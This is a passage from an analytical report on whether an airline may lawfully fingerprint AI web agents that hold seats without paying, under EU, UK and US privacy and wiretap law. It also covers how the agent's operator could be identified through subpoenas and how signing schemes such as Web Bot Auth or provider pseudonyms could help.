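The airline should have little difficulty showing a legitimate interest. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as one, with examples such as preventing unauthorised access and stopping attacks that overload a service. Finding someone in order to sue them can also qualify. In *Rīgas satiksme* (2017), a taxi passenger had opened a door into a passing trolleybus, and the transport company asked the police for the passenger's details so it could claim damages. The Court of Justice had no doubt that this was a legitimate interest,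 but added that EU law didn't oblige the police to hand over the details.

Necessity is a harder condition to meet. If limiting each visitor's holds would protect the airline's seats equally well, the airline would not need a fingerprint for that purpose. It might still need one to find out who was responsible for earlier holds. The airline has to decide which purpose it is pursuing, because a measure that is necessary for one may be excessive for the other.

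The balance depends on how intrusive the measure is, how it could affect the people concerned, and what they would reasonably expect. Someone who buys a ticket probably expects the airline to check for stolen cards, but may not expect it to record the rhythm of their typing.

The GDPR lets the airline keep a fingerprint only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. Fingerprints become less useful for linking visits as they age. *FP-Stalker* lost track of most browsers within a few months, so it would be difficult to justify keeping every visitor's fingerprint for years to link their visits. If a fingerprint becomes evidence in a particular dispute, the airline could reasonably keep it until the dispute is over.

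Using data for a new purpose requires a further test under Article 6(4). The result depends on how closely the new purpose is related to the old one, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences of the new use, and the safeguards that apply. If the airline stored fingerprints to stop card fraud and later compared them with its nightly visitor's fingerprint, it could argue that both uses protect its booking system. Selling the same fingerprints to advertisers would be much harder to defend.

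### A company's cloud agent

Suppose a travel firm uses agents in a provider's cloud to hold the seats. The GDPR protects people, not companies, so a record that identifies only the firm is not personal data. A record may be personal data if it also identifies the employee who gave the instruction, or if the firm is one person trading under their own name. Any passenger names the agents enter are personal data either way.

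The ePrivacy Directive also protects companies, so the airline might need consent to read the firm's equipment even though the GDPR barely applied. That depends on whether a rented server in a data centre counts as the firm's "terminal equipment", which is still an open question.

The EDPB's definition of terminal equipment is broad enough to include a machine running a web agent. It covers anything connected, directly or indirectly, to a public telecommunications network in order to send, process or receive information. The user may own the equipment, rent it or get it from someone else. The protection doesn't depend on whether the user started the communication or even knew about it, so it can cover an agent that works unattended.

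However, a cloud browser may not count as terminal equipment. The rule exists mainly to protect a person's private sphere, and a server that runs a standard browser for one customer after another contains little that is private to any of them. A device that only relays a communication is not terminal equipment, though a cloud browser also runs scripts and clicks buttons. A browser that stores a customer's cookies and logins seems closer to the customer's own device than one that starts empty each time.

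It is also unclear who would have to consent. The travel firm gives the instructions, the provider runs the browser, and a hosting company may own the machine. A self-hosted agent is a simpler case because the operator rents the server and controls everything on it.

Even if the server does count, the airline has strong arguments under the GDPR in this case. It would be examining a commercial visitor over a specific pattern of unpaid holds. The traits would mostly describe the provider's machines, so they would do little to identify the customer.

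### A person's local agent

If the agent runs in someone's everyday browser, the laptop is plainly its owner's terminal equipment, and Article 5(3) applies in full.

The fingerprint is also likely to be personal data, because the airline may be able to match it with a ticket the owner once bought. In *Breyer*, the website would have had to ask someone else for the name, whereas this airline has the name in its own files.

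The airline could still have a legitimate interest in making the match. As in *Rīgas satiksme*, it would be looking for a particular person who appeared to have caused it a loss. The case for fingerprinting is strongest if the airline compares only the fingerprints from the suspicious holds with its records and has a person review any match before it acts.

The owner has a right to object to the processing, and the airline would then have to stop unless it had compelling grounds or needed the data for a legal claim. The GDPR also requires the airline to tell people that it collects fingerprints and why. An operator who reads that notice learns what to disguise, but the airline doesn't have to publish its detection rules.

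None of this counts as the consent that Article 5(3) requires. If no exception applied when the airline's script read information from the laptop, a strong claim against the owner later wouldn't make the reading lawful.

### An ordinary visitor scanned to find agents

The airline doesn't know in advance which visitors are agents, so a script that looks for them has to examine every visitor. In the earlier example, with 100 agents among 10,000 daily visitors, the script would read the devices of 99 people for every agent.

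Fingerprinting these people is the hardest to justify. They have held no seats without paying, and the airline has no reason to suspect them. Their devices are plainly terminal equipment, and many of their fingerprints are unique. They asked to see fares, which the airline could have shown without reading their lists of fonts. The check may benefit them indirectly by keeping seats available, but the Working Party's exception was for security centred on the user.

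Some of them would also be blocked by mistake. Detectors can take privacy browsers for bots, as DataDome's did with Brave and Tor Browser, so people who try to avoid fingerprinting would be the most likely to lose access because of it. That counts against the airline in the balancing test.

How intrusive the scan is depends on what the airline wants to learn. To decide whether a visitor is an agent, or which product it is, the airline could analyse the session and delete the data within minutes. To recognise a visitor who returns each night, it has to keep fingerprints from earlier nights. If it kept everyone's for 30 nights, it would have about 297,000 records of visits by people who had nothing to do with the holds. To find a name, it would then have to compare some of those records with its customer files.

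The airline could reduce the problem by narrowing the scan. It could run the script only when a visitor tries to hold a seat, and keep fingerprints only from holds that end without payment. It could also check network addresses first and examine visitors from data centres more closely, although that would catch some people who use a VPN. Each of these measures would spare most ordinary visitors, and their availability weakens the airline's claim that it needs to scan everyone.

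### Enforcement and the case for an exception

Penalties aimed at browser fingerprinting itself seem to be rare. In a related case in March 2023, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined the scooter-rental company Cityscoot €125,000, mainly for tracking customers' locations too closely. The CNIL also objected to the company's use of Google's reCAPTCHA, which collected hardware and software information from customers' phones and sent it to Google for analysis. Cityscoot had neither told customers about this nor asked for their consent. The decision suggests that calling a tool a security measure isn't enough to avoid these requirements, especially if its supplier also analyses the data.

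Privacy advocates say that many sites ignore the law. Hanff (2026), a privacy campaigner rather than a regulator, reported that about 30% of the 100 leading English-language content sites he checked used an AI feature in Chrome for fingerprinting, Google advertising or both, without the consent that EU law requires.

The security industry's best argument is that consent can't work for security checks, because malicious visitors will click "Reject" and leave only honest visitors to be checked. Most sites also can't build their own detectors, so they depend on suppliers that learn to recognize new bots by comparing visits across many customers.

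Privacy advocates can reply that the same comparison also lets a security service track people. Fraud prevention and advertising use the same traits, and an outsider can't see what happens to them on the supplier's server. A broad exception for security would therefore depend heavily on companies keeping a promise to use the traits only for security, and users can't check whether they do.

The technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wants to abolish the separate rule for devices and apply the GDPR's legal grounds to all such data. A company could then rely on a legitimate interest instead of asking for consent. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, takes the opposite position in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It warned in March that the EU's reform plans still left access to people's devices unresolved, and called on legislators to reject them entirely.

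### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The reform they were arguing about is the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. For individuals, the Commission wanted to move the cookie rule into the GDPR wherever the information on a device was personal data.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a different position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It would keep the rule in the ePrivacy Directive, where it would still cover all information, not just personal data. The Council text lists six purposes, including technical security, for which a site could read a device without consent (Rijo, *EU Council text lists 6 cookie purposes that would need no consent*, 2026).

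This could help the airline, depending on what "security" includes. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) quotes a summary that mentions only "the security of the user's device", which detecting agents does not protect. But *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the exemption as covering the security of the service or the device. Protecting a booking system from disruptive agents fits that description much better.

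Even then, the access would have to be "solely related to and strictly necessary for" security, a stricter test than the Commission had proposed. Any later use of the personal data would have to be for the same purpose. A supplier that used the airline's data to improve its detector for other customers might argue that this was still for security, but a regulator might see it as serving the supplier's own commercial purposes.

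The Council also rejected the Commission's attempt to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had both opposed that change. Instead, the Council would add an article on pseudonymised data that resembles the *SRB* ruling. According to Cornelißen, such data would not be personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind it, but passing it to someone who can would again count as processing personal data. The airline would therefore be processing personal data if it gave an agent provider its records of the visits.

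None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, noted in late October that Parliament had not adopted a position, which it must do before negotiations can start. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments tabled by Parliament's members on the GDPR and ePrivacy alone. Cornelißen expects Parliament's position in February 2027. The Council would give member states 24 months after the new law takes effect to change their national rules, so the current consent rule is likely to apply until at least 2029.

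### The United Kingdom

The UK's equivalent of Article 5(3) is regulation 6 of the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the general requirement for consent but widened and clarified the exceptions. Most importantly for the airline, the Act lists examples of what can be strictly necessary for a service the user requested. These include preventing or detecting fraud in connection with that service, protecting information, and automatically authenticating the user.

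Under the new list, a British site has a good argument for fingerprinting a customer's device at login without consent, which the Working Party's opinion would have required. The airline's position is less certain, because someone who holds seats under invented names without intending to pay may be committing fraud, but someone who is only watching prices probably isn't. The airline would also have to show that scanning every visitor was strictly necessary.

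The Act also partly settles whether the rules cover information that a browser sends automatically. Under the amended regulation, gaining access to information on a device includes collecting or monitoring information that the device emits automatically. That wording seems to go further than the EDPB's cautious remarks about the abuse of headers, and may well cover TLS fingerprints.

In data protection law, the Act created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", for which a company doesn't have to carry out the balancing test. The list includes detecting, investigating and preventing crime, but not network security, which the Act gives only as an example of an interest that may be legitimate. A company relying on network security therefore still has to weigh the effect on visitors. An airline that suspected a crime could skip the balancing test, but would still have to show that using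 the fingerprints was necessary.

The Act raised the maximum fine for breaking the device rules from £500,000 to the UK GDPR maximum of £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

In December 2024, Google announced that it would stop prohibiting its advertising customers from using fingerprinting. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, called the decision irresponsible and said that fingerprinting was not a fair way to track people because it reduces their choice and control. The regulator's draft guidance on storage and access technologies, revised in July 2025 to reflect the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, applies the same consent rules to fingerprinting as to cookies. An airline that fingerprints visitors to detect fraud has a better case than an advertiser, but it would lose that advantage if its marketing department used the results.

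## What does US law allow, and how can an operator's name be obtained?

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so most of its rules on fingerprinting come from the states. California's matter most because they protect many people and have produced many lawsuits. The state's main privacy act gives the airline considerable freedom to run security checks. An older wiretapping law is riskier for the airline, and plaintiffs have used it to sue thousands of businesses over tracking software on their websites.

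### Which fingerprints California's privacy act covers

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies to businesses with global revenue of at least $26.6 million, according to Baker Donelson's *Consumer Data Privacy Law Guide*, and to smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale. It protects people who live in California, so a travel firm that uses web agents has no rights under it, though the employee who sends them out may have some.

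The CCPA defines personal information as anything that could reasonably be linked, directly or indirectly, with a particular person or household. It lists IP addresses and online identifiers as examples. It also covers uncertain matches. *Probabilistic Identifiers in CCPA* (Cook, 2019) quotes the act's definition of a probabilistic identifier as the identification of "a consumer or a device" with a certainty of "more probable than not".

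That means more than 50%. In the earlier example of 41 matching browsers, a match on the fingerprint alone (about 2%) would fall far short, but a match supported by a second clue (96%) would pass. Data that falls short can still be personal information, since IP addresses are on the list regardless. The definition also mentions devices, so the airline may have a probabilistic identifier if it can recognise last night's laptop, even if it doesn't know whose it is.

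A cloud agent's fingerprint is less likely to count as a unique identifier under the act. Usercentrics, which sells consent software, quotes the act as defining a unique identifier as something that can recognise a consumer, a family, or a device linked to them. A fingerprint shared by thousands of ChatGPT customers doesn't identify any one of them.

### Security checks, opt-outs and reuse

The airline must tell visitors what it collects and why, before or when it collects it, but it doesn't need their consent. This is the biggest difference from the EU's device rule.

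The act accepts "security and integrity" as a business purpose if the use is reasonably necessary and proportionate. It defines the phrase to cover resisting deceptive, fraudulent or illegal actions and helping to prosecute those responsible. This suits the airline better than the EU exception, which centres on the user's own security. Holding seats under invented names could well be deceptive, but using an agent to compare fares is not.

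Visitors can opt out of the sale of their data and its sharing for cross-site advertising, but they can't opt out of the airline's own security check or stop it from sending traits to a supplier that works only on its behalf. If the supplier also used the traits to build advertising profiles, the opt-out would apply.

Regulations from the state's privacy agency, CPPA (2026), limit how the airline can later use a fingerprint. The original purpose has to match what people would reasonably expect, given their relationship with the business, the kind of data and how clearly the business explained its purpose. For example, someone who gives a phone number to verify their identity at login expects the business to use it for that, not for marketing. Any new purpose must be disclosed and compatible with the original one, or the business needs consent. As under the GDPR, reusing fingerprints from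 card-fraud checks to look for the nightly visitor would be easier to defend than using them for marketing.

Typing data needs more care because the act treats keystroke rhythms as biometric information if they contain identifying information, and as sensitive if they are used to identify a particular person. A five-millisecond gap between an agent's keystrokes isn't anyone's biometric information, but the script that looks for such gaps also records how people type. The airline would face less legal risk if it deleted that data once it had decided that the visitor was human.

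Many other states have similar acts, but their coverage differs. Virginia's act does not protect people acting in a commercial or employment context, so it would not cover the travel firm's employee. Colorado's act exempts airlines.

### When a tracker counts as a wiretap

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967, when the concern was telephone tapping. Anyone injured by a violation can claim $5,000 for each one without proving any actual damage. Three of its sections have featured in lawsuits against websites:

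| Section | What it prohibits | What a plaintiff has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 631 | Reading a communication in transit without consent | that the data was the "contents" of a message, and that someone read it on the way |
| 632 | Recording a confidential communication | that the visitor could reasonably expect confidentiality |
| 638.51 | Using a pen register or a trap and trace device without a court order | that software captured addressing or similar information |

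A pen register originally recorded the numbers dialled from a telephone, and a trap and trace device recorded where incoming calls came from. The legislature added the section on these devices in 2015, mainly to regulate the police. However, it defined each as a "device or process", and plaintiffs argue that this includes software. On their theory, a visitor's browser sends a communication when it requests a page, and a tracker that passes the visitor's IP address to an advertising company records addressing information.

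Plaintiffs preferred this section because they didn't have to show that anyone had read a message. *SB 690 (Caballero)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes a business group as saying that lawsuits rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 about 18 months later.

This line of cases began with *Greenley v. Kochava* (2023), in which a federal judge allowed a claim against a data broker whose code collected location data inside other companies' phone apps. The judge reasoned that a "process" surely includes "software that identifies consumers, gathers data, and correlates that data through unique 'fingerprinting'". Most federal trial judges in California have since followed that reasoning.

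State trial judges have more often dismissed such claims. In *Licea v. Hickory Farms*, the judge saw no reason to treat a bare IP address as equivalent to the fingerprinting in *Greenley*. That ruling would not help the airline much, because the airline would be collecting an actual fingerprint. In May 2026 another judge held that the section does not apply to software on commercial websites, according to the law firm Finnegan.

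A plaintiff in federal court has to show a concrete injury. Inside Class Actions' *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* (2025) describes a case against the news site Politico over its visitors' browser and device data. The judge dismissed the case because such generic data was not private enough for its collection to count as a concrete injury. According to ZwillGen's *Appeals Court Cases May Finally Provide CIPA Section 638.51 Guidance*, most judges faced with this question have ruled the other way, especially when a company used the data to build profiles. One of those judges has sent the question to the Ninth Circuit.

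In August 2026 the California Court of Appeal, in *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, tentatively agreed with the federal judges that the definition of a pen register extends to the internet. But it found for the website, because a pen register identifies where a communication is going and a visitor's IP address shows where it came from. The same reasoning should apply to a browser fingerprint, which also describes the source. Tools that collect either one may still count as trap and trace devices, which the law defines by their ability to identify a source. The court would also let the plaintiff amend his complaint.

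### The 2026 amendment

California's legislature has since removed most of the incentive to sue. SB 690, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, abolishes private claims under section 638.51 over websites and apps. From 1 January 2027, only the state's Attorney General can bring them, according to Rijo (2026) in *Newsom bans one kind of private web tracking lawsuit*. The change also covers pending cases filed in the previous two years, though BakerHostetler expects constitutional challenges to that part in *Examining the Potential Effects of SB 690*.

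An earlier version of the bill would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's main prohibitions. The committee thought this too broad, so the bill's author agreed to limit it to pen registers. The bill protects companies of any size, although supporters presented it as relief for small businesses. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law*, criticises it for shielding the largest technology companies too.

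SB 690 does not make the tracking legal. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) points out that a future Attorney General could enforce the section more aggressively than the current one does. Pan, Kiefer and Landis's *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (2026) reports that plaintiffs are already turning to section 631, to the federal Wiretap Act, and to claims that a site's cookie banner misled people.

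Section 631 should be a smaller problem for most fingerprinting. Courts have treated search terms as the contents of a communication, but not contact details or location, and a screen size or a list of fonts seems closer to contact details and location. Recording behaviour is riskier because it can capture what someone types. In *Torres v. Prudential* (2025), a federal judge found that clicks, keystrokes and pointer movements became readable only after the software had stored and reassembled them, so nobody had read them in transit. Another supplier's software might work differently. Inside Class Actions' *2025 Website Wiretapping Roundup* (2026) includes the case.

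The airline can reduce the risk by running its own script, sending the results only to its own servers, and recording when a visitor presses keys but not which ones. Complaints are usually about a third party listening in, and a site is normally free to record what a visitor sends it directly. The airline has another reason to be careful if it wants to use the fingerprint as evidence, because Section 631 generally bars courts from admitting evidence obtained by violating it.

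Other states besides California have wiretapping laws, so an airline with customers in every state has to plan for those too. In Pennsylvania, an appeals court revived a suit against the shoe retailer Clarks over data it shared with an analytics company, according to Law360's *Pa. Panel Revives Clarks Website Visitor's Wiretap Suit*.

### Saving the evidence

If the airline has lawfully fingerprinted a visitor on thirty nights and wants the operator's name, it first has to stop its systems from deleting the logs. It needs the exact time, network address and port number of each request. Internet providers often put many customers behind one address and may need the port to tell them apart. The airline should also keep the raw browser traits, not just a hash of them, so that an expert can compare them later.

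The next step is deciding which company to ask. Public registers show which hosting company or internet provider controls an IP address, and the browser fingerprint or the way the agent types may identify the agent product. For a local or self-hosted agent, the fingerprint can also show which visits belong together, which is probably its most useful contribution.

The airline can then ask the company to preserve its records, but the company doesn't have to comply unless a court orders it to. US investigators, by contrast, can require a communications or cloud provider to keep existing records for 90 days, and can extend this for another 90. If a provider deletes its session logs after a month, most of the evidence may be gone before the airline has finished calculating its losses.

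### Suing an unknown defendant

American courts allow a plaintiff to sue "John Doe" and fill in the name later. After the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the case between Amazon and Perplexity, the airline's defendant would most likely be the agent's user, at least under the federal hacking law.

In federal court, neither side can normally demand evidence until both have met to plan the case, which is impossible if one of them is unknown. The plaintiff therefore asks the judge for permission to send subpoenas early. Many judges still use a test from *Columbia Insurance v. Seescandy.com*, a 1999 case in California:

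1. The plaintiff describes the defendant specifically enough to show that there is a real person or organisation to sue.
2. It lists what it has already done to find them.
3. It shows that its claim could survive a motion to dismiss.
4. It explains what it wants to ask, whom it wants to ask, and why the answer is likely to produce a name.

A web agent makes the first condition slightly harder to meet, because software can't be a defendant. The airline would have to argue that somebody set the agent running. A fingerprint that links thirty nights of holds helps, since it suggests one operator with a purpose rather than thirty unconnected customers who changed their minds. The match doesn't have to be conclusive, because at this stage the judge is deciding only whether the airline may ask for the operator's name.

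State courts can act quickly. The singer Ariana Grande sued unknown hackers in California on 27 July 2026, alleging that they stole and sold unreleased recordings. On 19 August the judge let her lawyers subpoena the internet platforms the hackers allegedly used. According to *Judge Says Singer Can Seek Third Party Internet Platform Info* (2026), he asked "notice to whom?" and saw no point in the usual 16 court days' notice.

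The subpoena request depends on where the agent runs. For a cloud agent, the airline would ask the provider which account had sessions on its site at the thirty recorded times. The shared fingerprint adds almost nothing to that search. For a self-hosted agent, the airline would ask the hosting company who was renting the address. For a local agent, the internet provider can name the household or office. If the response gives only an email address or the name of a server reseller, the airline needs another subpoena.

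### What a provider may disclose

The Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, restricts what communications services and public cloud services can reveal about their customers. It distinguishes between the contents of communications and records about the customer:

| Who is asking | Name, address and payment details | Other account records | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private business | subpoena | subpoena | not from the provider, unless the customer consents or another exception applies |
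| US investigators | subpoena | court order | search warrant |

The act allows providers to give records to private parties without a subpoena, but most won't, and other laws or their own privacy policies may prevent it. A cable company, for example, must notify a customer before identifying them under a court order in a civil case.

It isn't obvious how this 1986 law applies to web agents. A cloud browser processes data for the public over a network, which resembles the act's description of a remote computing service. If the act applies, the instructions a customer typed probably count as contents, so the airline could learn who held the account but not what that person told the agent to do. It would have to get the instructions from the customer, after naming that person as the defendant.

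The distinction also affects the unique code that Chocron and colleagues propose putting on the page, because the code would reach the provider as part of the contents. But the act mainly restricts disclosure, so the provider could probably search its own logs for the code and give the airline only the name on the account.

### When the visitor has a right to anonymity

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so courts require more from a plaintiff who wants to unmask a speaker. The best-known test comes from *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. The New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the speakers, quote the exact statements, and produce evidence for each element of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right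 to speak anonymously. The court denied the company's request because it had not shown that the posts harmed it.

In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), which concerned insults to a town councillor, the Delaware Supreme Court simplified this test. It kept the duty to notify the speaker but dropped the separate balancing. The plaintiff must have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment on the points it could be expected to prove without knowing who the speaker is. The councillor also failed to meet the court's standard.

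Holding an airline seat expresses very little, so a court would probably apply something closer to the *Seescandy* test. Judges have generally allowed subpoenas against people accused of illegal file sharing, who also have a weak claim to be speaking. If the agent had posted bad reviews of the airline under invented names, the stricter tests would apply. A fingerprint might help show that all the reviews came from one source, but it would not help the airline prove they were false.

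### From the account holder to the operator

The name on an account may not be the operator's. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a film company traced an illegal download to the internet connection of a man who ran an adult care home. The Ninth Circuit held that being the subscriber was not enough to make him a plausible defendant, because other people could have used the connection. The same problem arises when an office shares one agent account.

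The browser fingerprint becomes useful again once a defendant is named. The defendant has to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the harness's logs and access to the computers, so the airline can compare its stored fingerprint with those of a small number of machines. With a cloud agent there is no such machine to find, and the instructions in the account would be much better evidence.

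In a civil case, the airline has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Its expert would still need to explain the method's error rate, and the published experiments on agents don't provide one for telling two operators apart.

### The criminal route

If the seat holds look like fraud, the airline can report them to the police, who have stronger powers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US providers must comply with warrants and orders even for data they store abroad. However, investigators decide which cases to pursue, and unpaid seat holds may not be a high priority. A fingerprint could help persuade them by showing that one operator had targeted several airlines, but only if those airlines had collected comparable traits.

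In Europe, the e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets an authority in one EU country send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another, without going through that country's courts. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. An authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days while a request for the data is on its way.

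The rules are least strict for orders to identify someone. A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over subscriber details, or IP addresses needed solely to identify a user, for any criminal offence. Orders for content and most other traffic data need a judge and, with some exceptions, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The regulation covers hosting companies, internet providers and some other online services offered in the EU, even if the provider is based elsewhere. An agent provider is covered if it lets users communicate with one another or if storing data is a defining part of its service. That could include a cloud browser that keeps a customer's logins, but perhaps not one that starts empty each time.

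The airline can't issue these orders itself, and EU data protection law doesn't oblige the police to pass on to it the name they obtain (*Rīgas satiksme*).

### Where the trail ends

A subpoena can obtain only records that exist, and the United States has no general law that makes online services keep logs. A provider may have deleted its logs, or may have accepted a false name and an untraceable payment. If the operator runs both the agent and the model on their own computer, there is no agent provider to subpoena, and identifying the operator depends on the network address.

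A US subpoena also can't compel a foreign company over which the court has no jurisdiction. The airline would have to ask that country's courts for help, often under the Hague Evidence Convention, and many member countries refuse some or all requests for documents before trial. A European airline could more easily get evidence from an American agent provider, because a federal law lets a US court order a company in its district to provide evidence for a foreign lawsuit, even one that the plaintiff has not yet filed.

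If none of this produces a name, the federal suit will probably fail, because the plaintiff normally has only 90 days after filing to serve the defendant. The airline would still have its stored fingerprint, which might match if the operator later logged in from the same environment, but a match becomes less likely as the fingerprint ages.

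## Would signed identities do the job better?

The methods described so far are attempts to infer a visitor's identity from its traits. An agent could instead identify itself and attach proof. Under the leading proposal, Web Bot Auth, automated clients sign their requests with a cryptographic key. The signature identifies the agent's provider much more reliably than a fingerprint does, but in the proposal's current form it doesn't identify the operator.

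### How an agent signs a request

Signing uses two matching keys. The private key produces signatures, and the public key lets anyone check them. Backman, Richer and Sporny (2024), in *HTTP Message Signatures*, defined a general way to sign web messages, known as RFC 9421. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, adapt it to bots and agents. For a cloud agent, it works like this:

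1. The provider creates the two keys. It keeps the private key on its servers and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the provider's software writes out the parts of the request that the signature will cover. These include the name of the site and the provider's web address, along with the time of signing, an expiry time and a code for the key.
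3. The software signs this text with the private key. It then adds three headers to the request, containing the signature, a list of what it covers, and the provider's address.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a covered part, the check fails. The site also checks that the signature hasn't expired.

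A signature that covers only the site's name works for any page on that site, so anyone who obtained a copy could reuse it until it expired. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and, for more protection, cover the page as well.

Willison examined the headers of a signed ChatGPT request in August 2025. The signature covered the requested page, expired after one hour, and included a random value that lets a site detect reuse of the signature. The user-agent string was Chrome's, so without the signature the request might have looked like any other Chrome user's.

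### What a valid signature proves

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at the given address signed the covered parts of the request. They add that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

OpenAI puts the same ChatGPT address in every request that its cloud browser signs, so the airline can't tell from the signature which customer sent the agent.

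This is deliberate. The standard comes from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The group's charter, in *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, covers authenticating the agent and excludes authenticating its end user. Meunier and Major also warn that a key tied to one person would expose that person and make them easy to track.

The word "operator" can be misleading. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator but marks the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. In this report, those users are the operators and OpenAI is the provider.

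A self-hosted agent is different, because its operator could publish a key on their own website. The airline could then recognise the operator by their web address every night, even if the browser, IP address and key all changed. The address would be more stable than any fingerprint, but the operator could abandon it at any time and start again with another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, since their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

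### Who signs so far

RFC 9421 has been a proposed standard since February 2024, but Web Bot Auth is still a draft. The working group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval in April 2026. It adopted the current draft only on 1 September, according to the document history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

Several companies have started signing anyway. OpenAI says Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel automatically check its signatures for the sites they serve. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says Google signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking IP addresses too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out cloud browsers that can sign, but its *BrowserSigningConfigInput* shows that customers can turn signing off. Browserbase, the cloud browser company that came up in Perplexity's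 dispute with Cloudflare, offers signing to customers who ask for access to a test version.

All of these agents run in the cloud. Signing is harder for a local agent, because a provider that put its private key on every customer's laptop would soon lose control of it. The provider would have to sign each request from its own servers, or give each installation a separate key.

### Connecting the agent to a person or firm

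Several proposals go further than Web Bot Auth. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier with information attached for anyone who has to deal with it. One problem it addresses is that an investigator may not know whom to investigate after an incident. The airline could use an identifier to pick out the exact session that held its seats, but a new identifier for each session wouldn't show that two visits had the same operator.

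*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a legally accountable person or company. That would answer the airline's fourth question directly, provided someone had checked the identity properly.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could prove that a particular user had sent it. The method builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The agent has three tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and the third records that the user has authorised this agent and what it may do.

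A traveller could, for example, give an agent a signed token authorising it to hold two seats until Friday. The airline could refuse a third hold, and the traveller could not easily deny sending the agent. In the story of the assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan instead of cheesecake ingredients, the airline could have seen that the user had authorised only groceries. But the airline would have to ask for the tokens and understand the limits they set. A traveller who only wanted to compare fares might also not want to identify themselves.

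In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards institute, published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. The centre proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The proposal concentrated on use within businesses, which usually know who their users are, so the results may be less useful to a public website.

In *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth*, AWS says it intends to give customers their own keys once the protocol is final, which would be closer to what the airline needs. A supplier could then let one financial firm's agents make 100 requests a minute, stop them from creating accounts, and block all other signed agents. This suits firms that want their business partners to recognise them, but a private customer would probably not want every site they visited to see the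 same key.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the basic problem as intermediaries hiding the user from the site. The company has a partial solution for sites with their own accounts. According to its *Changelog*, these sites can now see when a recognised AI assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account. They can then block that account without blocking the assistant for everyone else. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a coalition with unnamed members is also taking agent identity to the IETF. The airline can't use Cloudflare's tool for its seat holds unless it makes visitors log in first.

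### A pseudonym that the provider can look up

A provider could help the airline recognise a customer without revealing the customer's name. It would send a pseudonym with each request, computed like this:

pseudonym = H(provider's secret, customer's account number, site's name)

The function H turns its inputs into a code that looks random. The same inputs always give the same code, but nobody without the secret can work backwards from the code to the account. The customer would have the same pseudonym at the airline every night and a different one at every other site. Two airlines could not identify the customers they share by comparing pseudonyms.

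Meunier and Major's draft allows a signature to cover extra headers, so the provider could sign the pseudonym together with the rest of the request. But the draft doesn't define a header for the pseudonym, and the IETF group would probably have to widen its charter before standardising one.

A cloud browser's fingerprint doesn't carry enough information to pick out one customer among five million, which takes about 22 bits. The pseudonym would provide all 22.

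It would also simplify the airline's request to the provider, because a single visit would be enough to find the account. The provider computes each customer's pseudonym for the airline's site and looks for the match. It can do this even after deleting its session logs, as long as it still has the secret and the account. If the provider releases the name only in response to a subpoena or similar order, the airline has just a code for its visitor until a court is involved.

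Pseudonyms might also have settled the argument between Cloudflare and Perplexity over whose requests had come through BrowserBase. A signature would have identified only BrowserBase, but giving each customer a pseudonym would have shown which requests came from the same customer.

A pseudonym still identifies an account, not the person behind it, so a blocked customer can get a new pseudonym by opening another account. A provider could make this harder by allowing only one account per payment card or verified person, but it would then have to collect more information about its customers.

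### Why an agent might not sign

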